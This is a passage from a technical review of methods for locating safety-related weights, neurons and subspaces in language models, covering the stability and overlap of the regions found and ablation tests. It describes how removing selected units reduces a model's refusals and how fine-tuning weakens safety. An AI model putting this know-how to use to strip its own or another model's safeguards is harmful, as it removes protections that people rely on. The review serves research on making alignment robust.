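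Units that rank high on both sets can still be important for safety. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) trained models separately for harmlessness and helpfulness and found around 15,000 neurons that were important for both. The researchers copied the activations of these neurons from one model into the other and measured the effect on both qualities. They conclude that safety and helpfulness need different activation patterns in the same neurons, and that this is why improving one can harm the other. A set difference would discard all these neurons, because it keeps only units that rank high on the safety set but not on the utility set.

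*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports a cleaner separation in reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. Removing the neurons associated with harmlessness lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by an average of 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tests. Removing those associated with helpfulness lowered accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points and usually raised it on harmlessness tests. Testing both directions is more convincing than showing only that safety can fail while utility survives, since utility tests may be less sensitive. However, the researchers removed each group from a reward model trained only for that objective, so the result doesn't show that the two groups would separate within a single model that had learned both.

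### Sorting units into four groups

In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2024) propose that safety training mainly teaches a model to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request, and gives it a few standard ways to refuse. If so, a small number of units might be enough to implement this behavior. They sort neurons, not individual weights, into four groups: exclusive safety units, exclusive utility units, complex units that serve both, and redundant units that serve neither.

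They score each neuron $j$ on a set of $N$ examples by how much its activation varies, multiplied by the squared size of the weights that carry it forward:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\left(x_{n,j}-\bar{x}_j\right)^2\cdot\|W_{:,j}\|_2^2 .$$

This gives each neuron a safety score $I_S$ and a utility score $I_U$. Neurons with the smallest sum $I_S+I_U$ are candidates for the redundant group. The largest values of $I_S-I_U$ indicate exclusive safety units, and the smallest indicate exclusive utility units. Li and Kim remove different proportions of each group, choose the group sizes based on how the removals affect safety and utility, and label the remaining neurons complex.

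| Group | Llama-2 7B chat | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive safety | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Exclusive utility | 13.3% | 6.8% |
| Complex | 70.6% | 85.2% |
| Redundant | 14.8% | 6.6% |

The large complex group fits the idea that safety and utility share most of the model, but it consists of the neurons left over after the other groups were identified. Li and Kim did not show that each of these neurons matters for both safety and utility, so the 70.6 percent figure does not measure their overlap.

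Removing the exclusive safety units from the Llama-2 model greatly reduced refusals and lowered average accuracy from 58.3 to 56.9 percent. Removing the exclusive utility units lowered accuracy to 42.7 percent and also made the model refuse noticeably less often. Either those units are not exclusive to utility or the model was too damaged to write a proper refusal. The model also became far worse at predicting ordinary text, which makes the second explanation plausible.

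Subtracting scores takes their sizes into account, whereas set difference treats a score just below the cutoff as zero. But subtraction needs the scores to be on a common scale, and here the scale depends on how varied the examples are. A neuron with an activation of 5 in every refusal has no variance, so its safety score is zero even if the model can't refuse without it. Because refusals are so alike, this scoring method could miss neurons that are active in all of them.

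Li and Kim also sorted the neurons of the Llama-2 base model into utility and redundant units. Of the 1.3 percent of neurons that became exclusive safety units after alignment, 1.14 percentage points had been utility units. Even the neurons that look most specific to safety had therefore mostly served general ability before alignment, so a neuron's label applies only to the version of the model that was tested.

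### The case against a separate safety subspace

Some methods for keeping models safe during fine-tuning assume that safety occupies its own subspace, a set of directions that further training could avoid. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The paper studied updates (the difference between a model's weights before and after training) instead of scoring the weights themselves.

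In one study, researchers took the largest directions of the update that turns a base model into its aligned version as the candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned model separately on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 harmful exchanges, and kept only the part of each resulting update that lay inside the candidate subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, it should capture the harmful update better than the mathematical one.

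The subspace captured equal shares of both, measured by squared size, and no more than random directions did. But the part inside the subspace affected behaviour more than a random part of the same size did. The table shows results for a quarter of the directions, with the random quarter drawn from the same alignment update. Another language model rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Model | Measure | Aligned model | Top quarter | Random quarter | Whole update |
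|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Mathematics accuracy | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.80 | 1.66 | 2.09 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Mathematics accuracy | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Harmfulness | 2.80 | 3.29 | 3.11 | 4.07 |
| Llama 2 7B | Mathematics accuracy | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 7B | Harmfulness | 1.74 | 2.34 | 1.91 | 3.41 |

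For the two smaller models, the top directions made both kinds of training more effective. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model's behaviour is generally sensitive to these directions, and that they have no particular link to safety.

The Llama 2 figures fit this conclusion less well. The top quarter produced 36 percent of the full increase in harmfulness, compared with 10 percent for a random quarter. The shares for mathematics were 40 and 30 percent. The alignment directions in this model therefore seem to matter more for harmfulness than for mathematics, although the accuracies are rounded and differ by only a few hundredths. Wei and colleagues also found their separable regions in the Llama 2 family.

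In a second experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned on a mixture of 80 percent mathematics and 20 percent harmful examples, then removed the part of the update inside the candidate subspace. Harmfulness fell, but so did the gain in mathematics. Removing the top directions reduced mathematical ability more than removing random ones did, and reduced harmfulness by a similar amount, so the filter did not selectively remove harmful behavior.

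The candidate subspace might have been the wrong one, so they also compared the updates with each other. They took enough of each update's leading directions to account for a chosen share of its squared size and measured the overlap with the same formula as $\phi$. Every pair overlapped more than random subspaces would. The mathematical and harmful updates overlapped most, more than the harmful and alignment updates, which affect safety in opposite ways. When they replaced the developers' alignment with their own safety training, the mathematical and safety updates overlapped most.

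Some of this overlap may come from the training procedure. The mathematical and harmful updates started from the same model and used the same settings, while the model's developers had produced the alignment update by a much longer process. That can't easily explain the result with the researchers' own safety training, though. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) also gives a reason not to treat real updates as random. Random updates would almost never touch a small safety-sensitive subspace, but according to the paper's theory, actual fine-tuning systematically violates this prediction. Any two real updates should therefore overlap more than chance predicts, so comparing the overlaps of different pairs is more informative than comparing each overlap with chance.

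Ponkshe and colleagues compared activations on 5,000 prompts from each of three collections, two of harmful prompts and one of mathematics problems. Activations from the two harmful collections did not always overlap more with each other than with those from the mathematics problems. However, one harmful collection consists of toxic statements and the other of questions and requests, so they differ in form as well as content. The overlap measure also favours the directions with the most activity, so a refusal direction that carries little of the total activity could be present without affecting the result much. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can find directions that control refusal in a particular model, but they dispute that these form a stable subspace that someone could edit without affecting anything else.

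The conclusion held in individual layers and with a different method of safety training, and general knowledge scores stayed steady throughout. However, the experiments covered only linear subspaces, so safety could be separable in some more complicated way.

### Updates that act mainly on harmful requests

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, had earlier found evidence of specialisation. They trained small models on an artificial language in which each input combines a task with an object, as "design" might be combined with a bicycle or a bomb. Neither part alone makes an input unsafe. Safety training taught the models to answer unsafe combinations with a single "null" token.

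They then examined the update $\Delta W$ to a feed-forward layer. The update's output directions were nearly at right angles to those of the existing matrix, much more so than after ordinary instruction training, so the update could add a signal that the layer did not already produce. The update's input directions responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones.

A single component of a weight update, $\sigma uv^\top$, changes the output for an input $a$ by $\sigma(v^\top a)u$, so its effect depends on the input. With $\sigma=2$ and $v=(0,1)$, the component leaves the output for a safe input $(3,0)$ unchanged but moves the output for an unsafe input $(3,1)$ by $2u$.

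Jain and colleagues also scaled the whole update up and down, which mainly changed how the models handled unsafe inputs. Scaling it beyond its trained size made a weaker form of safety training more effective without harming performance on safe inputs. This experiment provides better evidence than the geometry alone because it tests the models' behaviour.

However, a single null token is much simpler than a real refusal, which probably makes a specialised update easier to learn. Jain and colleagues found similar patterns in Llama models, but they did so by comparing base models with chat models, which have been trained to be helpful as well as safe.

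Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether safety updates share a direction. *Safety at One Shot* found that the gradients from different refusal examples lie in a small, similar subspace, so a single general refusal gives nearly the same direction as a whole batch. *You Snooze, You Lose* compared the weight changes that restored safety in versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained for eight different domains. The average cosine similarity between domains was 0.028, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For comparison, the unsafe and safe updates for the same domain had an average similarity of 0.207.

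The first result concerns one model's immediate response to different refusals, which are similar texts, while the second concerns the full change needed from eight different starting points. Both can be true if the useful direction is consistent within a model but changes as the model does. *You Snooze, You Lose* also found that safety affected activations in similar ways across domains, even though the weight changes were nearly unrelated. This is possible because different weight changes can have the same effect. For example, if two inputs are always equal, adding 1 to the weight on either one changes the output by the same amount, yet the cosine similarity between the two weight changes is 0.

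### Different objects, different tests

The studies by Wei and colleagues, Ponkshe and colleagues and Jain and colleagues seem to conflict, but a set of separate weights is not the same as a separate subspace. Suppose safety training and mathematics training change a small matrix by

$$\Delta_{\text{safety}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta_{\text{maths}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

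The two updates share no weights, so their IoU is 0. The safety update responds only to the first input and the mathematics update only to the second, the kind of specialisation that Jain and colleagues describe. But both write to the first output, so the overlap measure used by Ponkshe and colleagues, which compares output directions, would be 1. Projecting onto the safety update's output direction would also keep all of the mathematics update.

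Conversely, two updates can change exactly the same weights but have output directions at right angles. This happens if one update adds 1 to both weights in a column and the other adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. Overlap in the weights changed therefore can't replace similarity of output direction as a measure, or vice versa.

The tests differ too. Wei and colleagues found that removing certain weights from a finished model harmed refusals more than general ability. Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether a subspace could filter harmful learning out of later training without losing useful learning, which is a harder test. Refusals could depend heavily on a few weights even in a model where no projection passes this test. Orgad and colleagues found evidence of partly separate weights for a different behaviour, giving harmful answers.

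A non-empty set difference is therefore weak evidence of a separate safety mechanism. It shows that, at the chosen cut-offs, some weights rank high on one calibration set and not on the other. Li and colleagues have studied whether a different safety set would leave the same weights. The negative results count against defences that project updates onto output directions, but safety updates may still be distinct on the input side. Comparing the input directions of safety and utility updates, using harmful and harmless requests on the same subjects, would test this more directly.

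## How much rankings change with the number and source of examples

A new sample of harmful requests and refusals will change a safety region somewhat, even if the model and scoring method stay the same. Larger samples reduce this variation, but they don't make up for a narrow source, because a thousand requests from one collection still have that collection's subjects and phrasing.

### The habit of using 128 examples

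Safety researchers took the practice of using 128 calibration examples from compression research, where GPTQ and Wanda had made it customary. Wei and colleagues adopted both the Wanda score and the number of examples. *LSSF* says it uses 128 examples for consistency with Wei and colleagues. Compression researchers still use this number too. For example, *PALS* (Jamshidi and Shvets, 2026) calibrates on 128 segments of web text from C4.

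Safety researchers kept the number of calibration examples used in compression research but used less text. Wei and colleagues' 128 pairs contain about 22,500 tokens with whole refusals, or 9 percent of the text in a typical compression set. With only the opening judgement of each refusal, they contain about 6,300 tokens, or 2 percent. The smaller token count is not much larger than the 4,096 inputs to a typical layer in a 7-billion-parameter model.

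### Tests of sample size

*LSSF* directly tests the effect of the number of examples. Its method repairs models whose refusals have weakened during fine-tuning. It uses refusals to find the main output patterns in each layer, keeps the part of a safety correction that lies within those patterns, and adds that part to the fine-tuned weights. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 8B model to sort Yahoo Answers questions by topic, then applied the method with between 16 and 512 calibration examples. HarmfulQA and CATQA, like AdvBench, are collections of harmful requests.

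| Calibration examples | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting accuracy | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Refusal rate, AdvBench | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Refusal rate, HarmfulQA | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Refusal rate, CATQA | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The results settle by 32 or 64 examples, so the repair does not depend much on sample size. This is weak evidence about the ranking, though, because the test measures the repaired model's behaviour, not the directions each sample selects. Refusal rates are already close to their maximum with 32 examples, and quite different sets of directions might all reach 0.99. The test also covers only one model and one task.

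Orgad and colleagues found in preliminary tests that 412 utility examples worked better than 128 and that going above 412 brought no meaningful improvement, but they do not give the figures. When they built target sets for a single kind of harm, they required at least 50 examples because smaller sets often damaged the model's general ability. The 16-example result for *LSSF* is similar, since the largest loss was a 0.10 drop in sorting accuracy.

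Noise in the scores could explain why small target sets damage general ability. Orgad and colleagues average signed scores and select at most about one weight in 100,000. Suppose that many irrelevant weights each contribute +1 or −1 at random on every example. With 50 examples, about one in 100,000 of them will by chance average about 0.6 or more in the direction used for selection. With 412 examples, that figure falls to about 0.21. A weight that really contributes 0.4 on every example would therefore rank below those irrelevant weights with the smaller set, but would still be selected with the larger one.

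Weights that rank high on the safety set by chance are also likely to be important. A weight needs large effects on individual examples to get a high average by chance, and weights with large effects on many kinds of text probably matter for general ability. The utility set should keep some of them from being mistaken for safety-relevant weights, but if it is small too, its ranking will also be noisy.

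Noise of this kind shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Going from 128 to 412 examples removes about 44 percent of it, and removing 44 percent of the remainder would take about 1,300 examples, so it is unsurprising that Orgad and colleagues saw little benefit beyond 412.

### Why similar refusals add little information

The square-root rule assumes every example provides independent evidence, but refusals tend to repeat one another. When Li and colleagues measured how similar their safety sets were in meaning, they compared only the requests, because refusals are "largely uniform in semantics".

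Suppose a weight's score on each example has two parts, one due to the wording that all the refusals share and one due to the particular request. Call the variance of the wording part, over all the ways a model might refuse, $\sigma_w^2$, and the variance of the request part $\sigma_r^2$. The average score over $n$ examples then has variance

$$\sigma_w^2 + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{n}.$$

Adding examples with the same stock refusal reduces only the variance that comes from the requests, not the variance that comes from the wording. If each variance is 1 for a single example, the total is 2 for one example, 1.06 for 16 and 1.01 for 128. Two refusals with independent wordings would have a total variance of 1, so 128 stock refusals provide about as much information as two varied ones. Real refusals are less uniform than this, so the calculation exaggerates the problem, but a few dozen refusals with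 varied wording could still be more informative than several hundred stock ones.

Token counts overstate the information in a safety set even more. Once a model has written "I cannot", the next few words are nearly fixed, so many refusals repeat the same sequence. A set of 6,300 tokens may be close to 128 copies of the same 50 tokens.

Uniform refusals also make a ranking look more stable than it is. Two samples with the same refusal wording will tend to produce similar rankings, because the largest possible source of variation is the same in both. The shared gradient direction in *Safety at One Shot* shows how consistent refusals are, but not whether it would stay the same if the model refused in a different style.

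### Ten safety sets and four methods

In February 2026, Li and colleagues published the most thorough test of how the source of examples affects safety regions. They use the term "convergent identifiability" for the condition that different safety datasets should lead to the same region. If a method met this condition perfectly, the regions from any number of datasets would have an IoU of 1.

They tested four published methods: Wei and colleagues' selection of weights by SNIP and Wanda scores, SafeNeuron, SafeLayer and NLSR. NLSR trains small LoRA matrices to make a model safer, reduces their rank and selects the largest 20 percent of their entries. Its examples are not a calibration set in the strict sense, because the method trains on them before it selects any entries.

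For the three methods that yielded regions to compare, Li and colleagues used the original researchers' safety set and nine new sets of the same size and format from PKU-SafeRLHF. They then removed the utility region, which they found with the same method and a single Alpaca-based set. The ranges below cover three or four models for each method and, for SNIP and Wanda, several cut-offs.

| Method | Unit | Examples per set | IoU of ten safety regions | IoU after removing utility |
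|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Weight | 128 | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Weight | 128 | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neuron | 200 | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Entry of a LoRA matrix | 2,000 | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Li and colleagues conclude that current methods do not find a stable region independent of the dataset. Their conclusion concerns the methods' consistency, and they do not dispute that the methods can be effective in particular settings. They tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for larger or newer models.

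The results for SNIP and Wanda vary little between models. SNIP's overlap was 0.29 to 0.42 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model and 0.30 to 0.42 in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which Orgad and colleagues describe as lacking explicit alignment training. Rankings from ten safety sets can apparently overlap just as much in a model that has had much less training in refusal. This weakens the case for treating overlap as a sign of a safety mechanism, since the overlap may reflect how the model processes that kind of text.

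NLSR is the exception, with an overlap of 0.39 in Llama 3 8B, 0.45 in Qwen2.5-7B and only 0.01 in Mistral-7B. Its ten sets each had 2,000 examples from the same version of PKU-SafeRLHF, so neither small samples nor different datasets explain the low overlap. Part of the explanation may be that LoRA stores an update as the product of two matrices, and many different pairs of matrices have the same product. For example, swapping two columns of the first matrix and the matching two rows of the second moves the large entries but leaves the product unchanged. Two training runs could therefore learn the same update and still have few selected entries in common.

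### What an overlap of 0.29 means

Chance is one standard of comparison. If two random sets each contain a fraction $q$ of all weights, they share $q^2$ of the weights and together cover $2q-q^2$, so their expected IoU is about

$$\frac{q}{2-q}.$$

For two random 1 percent sets, this is about 0.005, and for two 9 percent sets it is 0.047. For ten random sets it is

$$\frac{q^{10}}{1-(1-q)^{10}},$$

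which is about $10^{-19}$ at 1 percent. A model with seven billion weights would almost certainly not have a single weight in all ten sets. Every figure in the table is therefore far above chance, including the 0.01 for NLSR.

However, regions can easily overlap more than they would by chance. A Wanda ranking depends partly on the sizes of the weights, which are the same for every dataset, so ten sets of recipes would also produce regions that overlap far more than random ones. Li and colleagues used only one utility set, so their results do not show whether safety sets agree with one another more than ten sets of ordinary text would.

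With SNIP, the regions from all ten sets had an overlap of 0.29 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model when each region was the top 1 percent of weights. The ten sets agree on more than 29 percent of each region, because the overlap's denominator is the union of the regions, which is larger than any one of them.

The overlap figure does put limits on the shared part. Let every region have size 1, and let $c$ be the size of the core, the weights that appear in all ten regions. Each region then has $1-c$ outside the core. Adding these leftovers across the regions gives $10(1-c)$, but this sum counts a weight once for every region that contains it. A weight outside the core appears in at least one region and at most nine, so the number of distinct leftover weights is between $10(1-c)/9$ and $10(1-c)$. The overlap $J$ is the core divided by the core plus the distinct leftovers, which gives

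$$\frac{c}{c+10(1-c)} \;\le\; J \;\le\; \frac{c}{c+10(1-c)/9}.$$

Solving each side for $c$ gives

$$\frac{10J}{9+J} \;\le\; c \;\le\; \frac{10J}{1+9J}.$$

With $J=0.29$, the core makes up between 31 and 80 percent of each region. At 80 percent, every weight outside the core belongs to only one region. At 31 percent, every weight outside the core is missing from exactly one region, so a single unusual set could exclude from the core a weight that the other nine all select. The overlap figure alone does not distinguish these cases, which would have very different implications for whether a safety region exists.

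The next table gives the limits for the Llama-2 model with both cut-offs at 1 percent. If regions differ in size after the subtraction, the percentages refer to the average region.

| Score | IoU | Smallest possible core | Largest possible core |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.29 | 31% | 80% |
| SNIP, utility removed | 0.20 | 22% | 71% |
| Wanda | 0.57 | 60% | 93% |
| Wanda, utility removed | 0.31 | 33% | 82% |

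The overlap across all ten sets also determines a minimum for the average agreement between pairs. For $J=0.29$, pairs share the least when the core, the weights selected with all ten sets, is about half of each region and every other selected weight appears in exactly four of the ten regions. Two regions then share 67 percent of their weights on average, a pairwise IoU of about 0.50. For Wanda's 0.57, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 0.73. Comparing only two sets would therefore have given much higher numbers, on average, from the same regions.

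Even a real and stable ranking would not give an IoU of 1, because small differences in score move some weights across the cut-off. If the scores from two sets were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9 across all weights, the sets would share a little over half of their top 1 percent, for an IoU of about 0.37. With a correlation of 0.98, the median that Liu and colleagues found between samples of one text source, they would share nearly four fifths, for an IoU of about 0.65. Real importance scores probably have more extreme values than a normal distribution, which could make the top of the list steadier, but perfect overlap is still unrealistic.

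The effect of the cut-off in Li and colleagues' results fits this picture. As they enlarged the region from the top 1 percent to the top 9 percent, SNIP's overlap in the same model rose from 0.29 to 0.42 and Wanda's from 0.57 to 0.72. Chance agreement between ten sets is negligible at either size, so it can't explain the rise. They suggest, as one possible explanation for their results, that a safety region exists but has no precise boundary. If so, changing the examples would change many of the borderline weights selected, even if the weights at the centre stayed the same.

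### What the subtraction removes

The overlap fell for every method when Li and colleagues removed the utility region. For SNIP on Llama-2, with cut-offs of 1 percent for safety and 2 percent for utility, the overlap fell from 0.29 to 0.18.

The subtraction causes a drop like this only when it removes a larger share of the weights common to all regions than of the weights in their union. Suppose ten regions of 100 weights have 80 weights in common, and each has 20 that no other region has. The overlap is $80/280$, or 0.29. If the subtraction removes half of the common weights and half of each region's own weights, the overlap is $40/140$, which is still 0.29. If it removes half of the common weights but only a quarter of each region's own, the overlap falls to $40/190$, or 0.21.

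The weights that all ten safety sets select are therefore more likely to be utility weights than those that only some sets select. In the SNIP example, if the subtraction removed a fifth of the weights in the union, it must have removed half of the core. Much of what the safety sets share seems to be the general ability that any fluent reply requires.

Wanda's lead over SNIP also shrinks after the subtraction. With both cut-offs at 1 percent, Wanda's overlap in the Llama-2 model falls from 0.57 to 0.31 and SNIP's from 0.29 to 0.20, which narrows the gap from 0.28 to 0.11. This is probably because the large weights that make Wanda's safety regions overlap also rank high on the utility set, so the subtraction removes many of them and leaves weights whose rank depends more on the examples. SafeNeuron's overlap falls even more, from 0.62 to 0.16 in the same model.

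These results are a problem for the standard design, which treats the utility-isolated region as the most specific to safety, because that region is also the part of the ranking that changes most with the safety set. The low overlap does not prove that the isolated weights are unrelated to safety, since small sets of weights near a boundary are bound to be less stable. But a list of such weights from a single sample of 128 examples poorly predicts the list from another sample.

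### New samples and new sources

Some of the disagreement comes from sampling and some from the source of the examples. Li and colleagues' data can partly separate the two, because nine of the ten sets for each method are samples from the same collection.

The most detailed test used SafeNeuron on Llama 3 8B, after removing utility neurons. When the nine PKU-SafeRLHF sets were added one by one to the original set, the last one reduced the overlap by only 3.3 percent, so the region appeared to be stabilizing. When the order was reversed and the original set was added last, it reduced the overlap by 23.7 percent. The final overlap is 0.19 in both orders because the ten sets are the same.

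The original set came from a different collection, and its requests differed slightly in meaning from the rest. Each pair that included it had an IoU at least 0.10 lower than any pair of the other nine. A curve that flattens as a researcher adds samples from one source can therefore give false reassurance. The overlap can only fall or stay the same as sets are added, and after eight or nine similar sets, another similar one excludes little more.

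The nine similar sets did not agree well with each other either, although their average meanings were almost identical, with cosine similarities close to 1. If adding the original set cut the overlap by 23.7 percent, to 0.19, the overlap among the other nine must have been about 0.25. So in this case, most of the gap from perfect overlap existed before the source changed. Larger samples might close some of that gap, but Li and colleagues kept the sample size fixed for each method.

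They also measured how much the overlap varied between random seeds for SNIP and Wanda. They drew the original set five times and recalculated its overlap with the other nine sets, and the standard deviation never exceeded about 0.01. The reported overlap therefore does not depend on one lucky draw of the original set. However, the other nine sets stayed fixed, and every new draw came from the same collection of AdvBench requests and refusals. The test also does not measure how much a safety region changes between draws.

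### Similar subjects, similar regions

Li and colleagues used their single-category sets to test the effect of subject matter. For each pair of sets, they compared similarity in meaning with the overlap between the two utility-isolated regions.

More similar requests tended to produce more similar regions. With Wanda, the correlation was between 0.75 and 0.77 on the two Llama-2 models. With SNIP, it was 0.68 on the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.51 to 0.52 on the smaller one, where it was not statistically significant. The similarity measure excluded refusals, and both Wanda and SNIP measure a weight's importance to the response, so the subject of a request evidently affects which weights look important while the model declines it.

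SafeNeuron showed a much weaker link, with correlations of 0.12 to 0.28. At the highest of these, similarity in meaning would account for about 8 percent of the variation in overlap, compared with nearly 60 percent at Wanda's highest correlation. Li and colleagues suggest that SafeNeuron may depend more on patterns internal to the model. SafeNeuron may also respond to features of the requests that a general measure of meaning does not capture, such as their length or form.

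The Wanda and SNIP correlations are based on only ten pairs, drawn from five kinds of harm. Each set of examples appears in four pairs, so one unusual set can affect 40% of the points. The usual significance tests assume independent points, so the reported p-values of 0.01 to 0.13 are too low. The SafeNeuron results use 66 pairs from 12 kinds of harm, but those pairs share sets in the same way. Low overlap between the regions for two subjects also does not show whether removing either region would change the model's behaviour in the same way.

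### Whole layers

Ranking layers instead of individual weights might give steadier results, since a model has billions of weights but only a few dozen layers. Li and colleagues tested this in two stages in SafeLayer and got different results from each.

The first stage compares the model's representations of harmful and ordinary questions, which diverge in the middle layers until the difference levels off in the later ones. Li and colleagues tested the original harmful questions and nine new sets in Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and Phi-3 models, and found that the divergence began and levelled off in much the same places each time. They kept the ordinary questions fixed, so the result shows only that the choice of harmful questions matters little.

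The second stage extends the range of scaled layers one layer at a time and counts how many of 731 harmless but alarming-sounding questions the model refuses. The range that changes the count most is supposed to mark the safety layers.

The original code for counting refusals was not available when Li and colleagues tried to reproduce this stage, so they used both a keyword search and a GPT-4 judge. They checked each method against a person's ratings of 100 answers per model, and GPT-4 matched those ratings more closely for all four models. Neither method reproduced the published number of refusals for the unaltered Llama 2 model.

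They then used the GPT-4 judge with two new sets of alarming questions from OR-Bench. For Llama 2, the counts peaked when the range ended at layer 16, 20, 24 or 29, depending on the set and on which peak they chose. For Llama 3, the possible endpoints were layers 13, 16 and 28. There was no clear endpoint for Phi-3 with the new sets, or for Gemma even with the original set.

The finding that harmful and ordinary questions diverge in the middle of the model is much more stable than any precise boundary. Even with larger units, the result still depended on the examples, because the second stage had to turn a gradual change into a yes-or-no decision about each layer.

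### Why NeST appears more stable

Behrouzi and colleagues report much higher agreement for NeST, which selects feed-forward neurons whose activity helps a probe recognise harmful prompts. When they switched to a different collection of harmful prompts, the IoU between the two sets of selected neurons averaged 90.2 percent across ten models from the Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma families. It ranged from 83.9 to 94.9 percent and was above 90 percent for six models. They conclude that the neurons reflect harmfulness and refusal in general rather than one particular dataset.

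Their study differs from Li and colleagues' in several ways that affect the numbers.

| | SNIP and Wanda | SafeNeuron | NeST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Single weight | Row or column of a matrix | Feed-forward hidden unit |
| What the score measures | Importance for writing a refusal | Effect of removal on the processing of a harmful request | Difference between harmful and harmless prompts |
| Cut-off | Top 1 to 9 percent | High rank on every request | Well above the layer's average |
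| Sets compared | Ten | Ten | Two |
| Overlap | 0.28–0.72 | 0.48–0.62 | 0.84–0.95 |

The number of sets makes a large difference to the measured overlap. Suppose Behrouzi and colleagues had used ten harmful collections, selected the same number of neurons each time, and found an average pairwise IoU of 0.90. The overlap across all ten would have been between 0.51 and 0.83, depending on how the disagreements were distributed. Wanda's range of 0.55 to 0.72 lies entirely inside that interval, but SNIP's does not, so the number of sets explains only some of the contrast.

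Ranking neurons rather than individual weights probably also makes the rankings more stable, since each neuron involves thousands of weights and there are far fewer neurons to confuse. But SafeNeuron also selects neurons, and the regions it found still varied considerably.

The harmless prompts, which Behrouzi and colleagues kept the same in both runs, may be a stronger influence. These prompts were reasoning problems, and a probe that relied partly on their style would select much the same neurons whichever harmful prompts were used. Li and colleagues also used one fixed utility set, but only to remove weights after scoring, so it could not add any to the safety regions.

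In their main experiments, Behrouzi and colleagues appear to set the threshold at three standard deviations above the layer's average, which about one value in 740 would exceed in a normal distribution. Li and colleagues found lower overlap with stricter cut-offs, so this strict threshold, by contrast, should make NeST look less stable. NeST's overlap is still high, which suggests that some neurons score far above the rest.

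In NeST's other stability test, Behrouzi and colleagues retrained the probe on the same prompts with a different random seed. The selected neurons overlapped by only 76.8 percent on average, ranging from 63.3 percent for Qwen2.5-7B to 90.5 percent for the smallest Llama model. In nine of the ten models, changing the seed altered the selection more than changing the harmful prompts did. The researchers attribute this mainly to neurons that are redundant or close to the threshold.

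A probe's measurement could plausibly depend more on its random starting weights than on its training data. When a layer has more neurons than the probe has training prompts, many different probes can separate the two groups equally well. Gradient training changes the probe's weights only along combinations of the activations from its training prompts, and leaves any other component of the starting weights unchanged. Two probes that start from the same random weights will therefore keep some of the same random pattern, even when they are trained on different prompts.

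Behrouzi and colleagues kept the probing configuration fixed when they compared datasets, possibly including the seed. If the two probes started from the same random weights, that could explain some of their 90 percent agreement. Changing the prompts and the seed together would probably give an overlap below 77 percent. Averaging the probe's weights over many seeds before applying the threshold would remove most of the random variation and leave the effect of the data.

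## Testing whether a calibration set represents the behaviour

One way to test whether a calibration set represents a behaviour is to remove the weights found with it, then see whether the behaviour changes on examples from another source while the model's other abilities stay intact. This is a better test than measuring how much the set's weight ranking overlaps with another set's, which cannot show whether either set represents the behaviour. Two safety sets can select nearly the same weights without representing safe behaviour well, for instance because both consist of short English refusals. They can also select different weights that serve the same function.

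### Different weights with the same effect

Suppose ten weights each add 1 to a refusal signal, and the model refuses whenever the total is at least 6. Removing the first five weights lowers the total to 5, so the model stops refusing. Removing the other five instead has the same effect, even though the two groups share no weights and their intersection over union (IoU) is therefore 0. Removing any four weights leaves the total at 6, so the model still refuses.

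Something similar can happen in real models. Orgad and colleagues tried two methods of scoring refusal on Llama 3.1 8B. The methods chose sets of weights that overlapped by only 0.02 percent, but removing either set had similar effects.

In the example, each group of five weights is necessary, since the model does not refuse without it. Neither group is sufficient, because five weights alone give a total of only 5. A removal experiment can show that a group is necessary, but not that it is sufficient or that it is the only necessary group.

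Changing the selected weights in ways other than setting them to zero would give more evidence about what they do. In a February 2026 talk recorded by Bau Lab (2026), a research group that studies the inner workings of neural networks, Hadas Orgad described shrinking the weights and finding nothing interesting. Orgad had not tried enlarging them. If enlarging them made harmful answers more common, that would be better evidence that the weights promote the behaviour.

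A selected group can also contain weights that the effect does not require. Orgad and colleagues tested this by removing only the selected weights within a limited band of layers. For refusal, removing those in a band of less than a sixth of the layers reproduced the effect of removing the whole selection, so the selected weights in the other layers were not needed. They found no such narrow band for harmful answers. Half the layers were enough in Llama 3.1 8B, but not in two larger Qwen models. A weight can therefore score highly without being needed for the measured effect, and the size of a safety region is a poor guide to how many weights the behaviour requires.

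### From one source of requests to another

Orgad and colleagues scored weights on harmful answers to 412 AdvBench requests and used another 100 to choose the cut-offs. They selected 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the weights, which would be 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. They then tested the altered models on five categories of HEx-PHI requests: malware, physical harm, privacy violations, adult content and hate speech.

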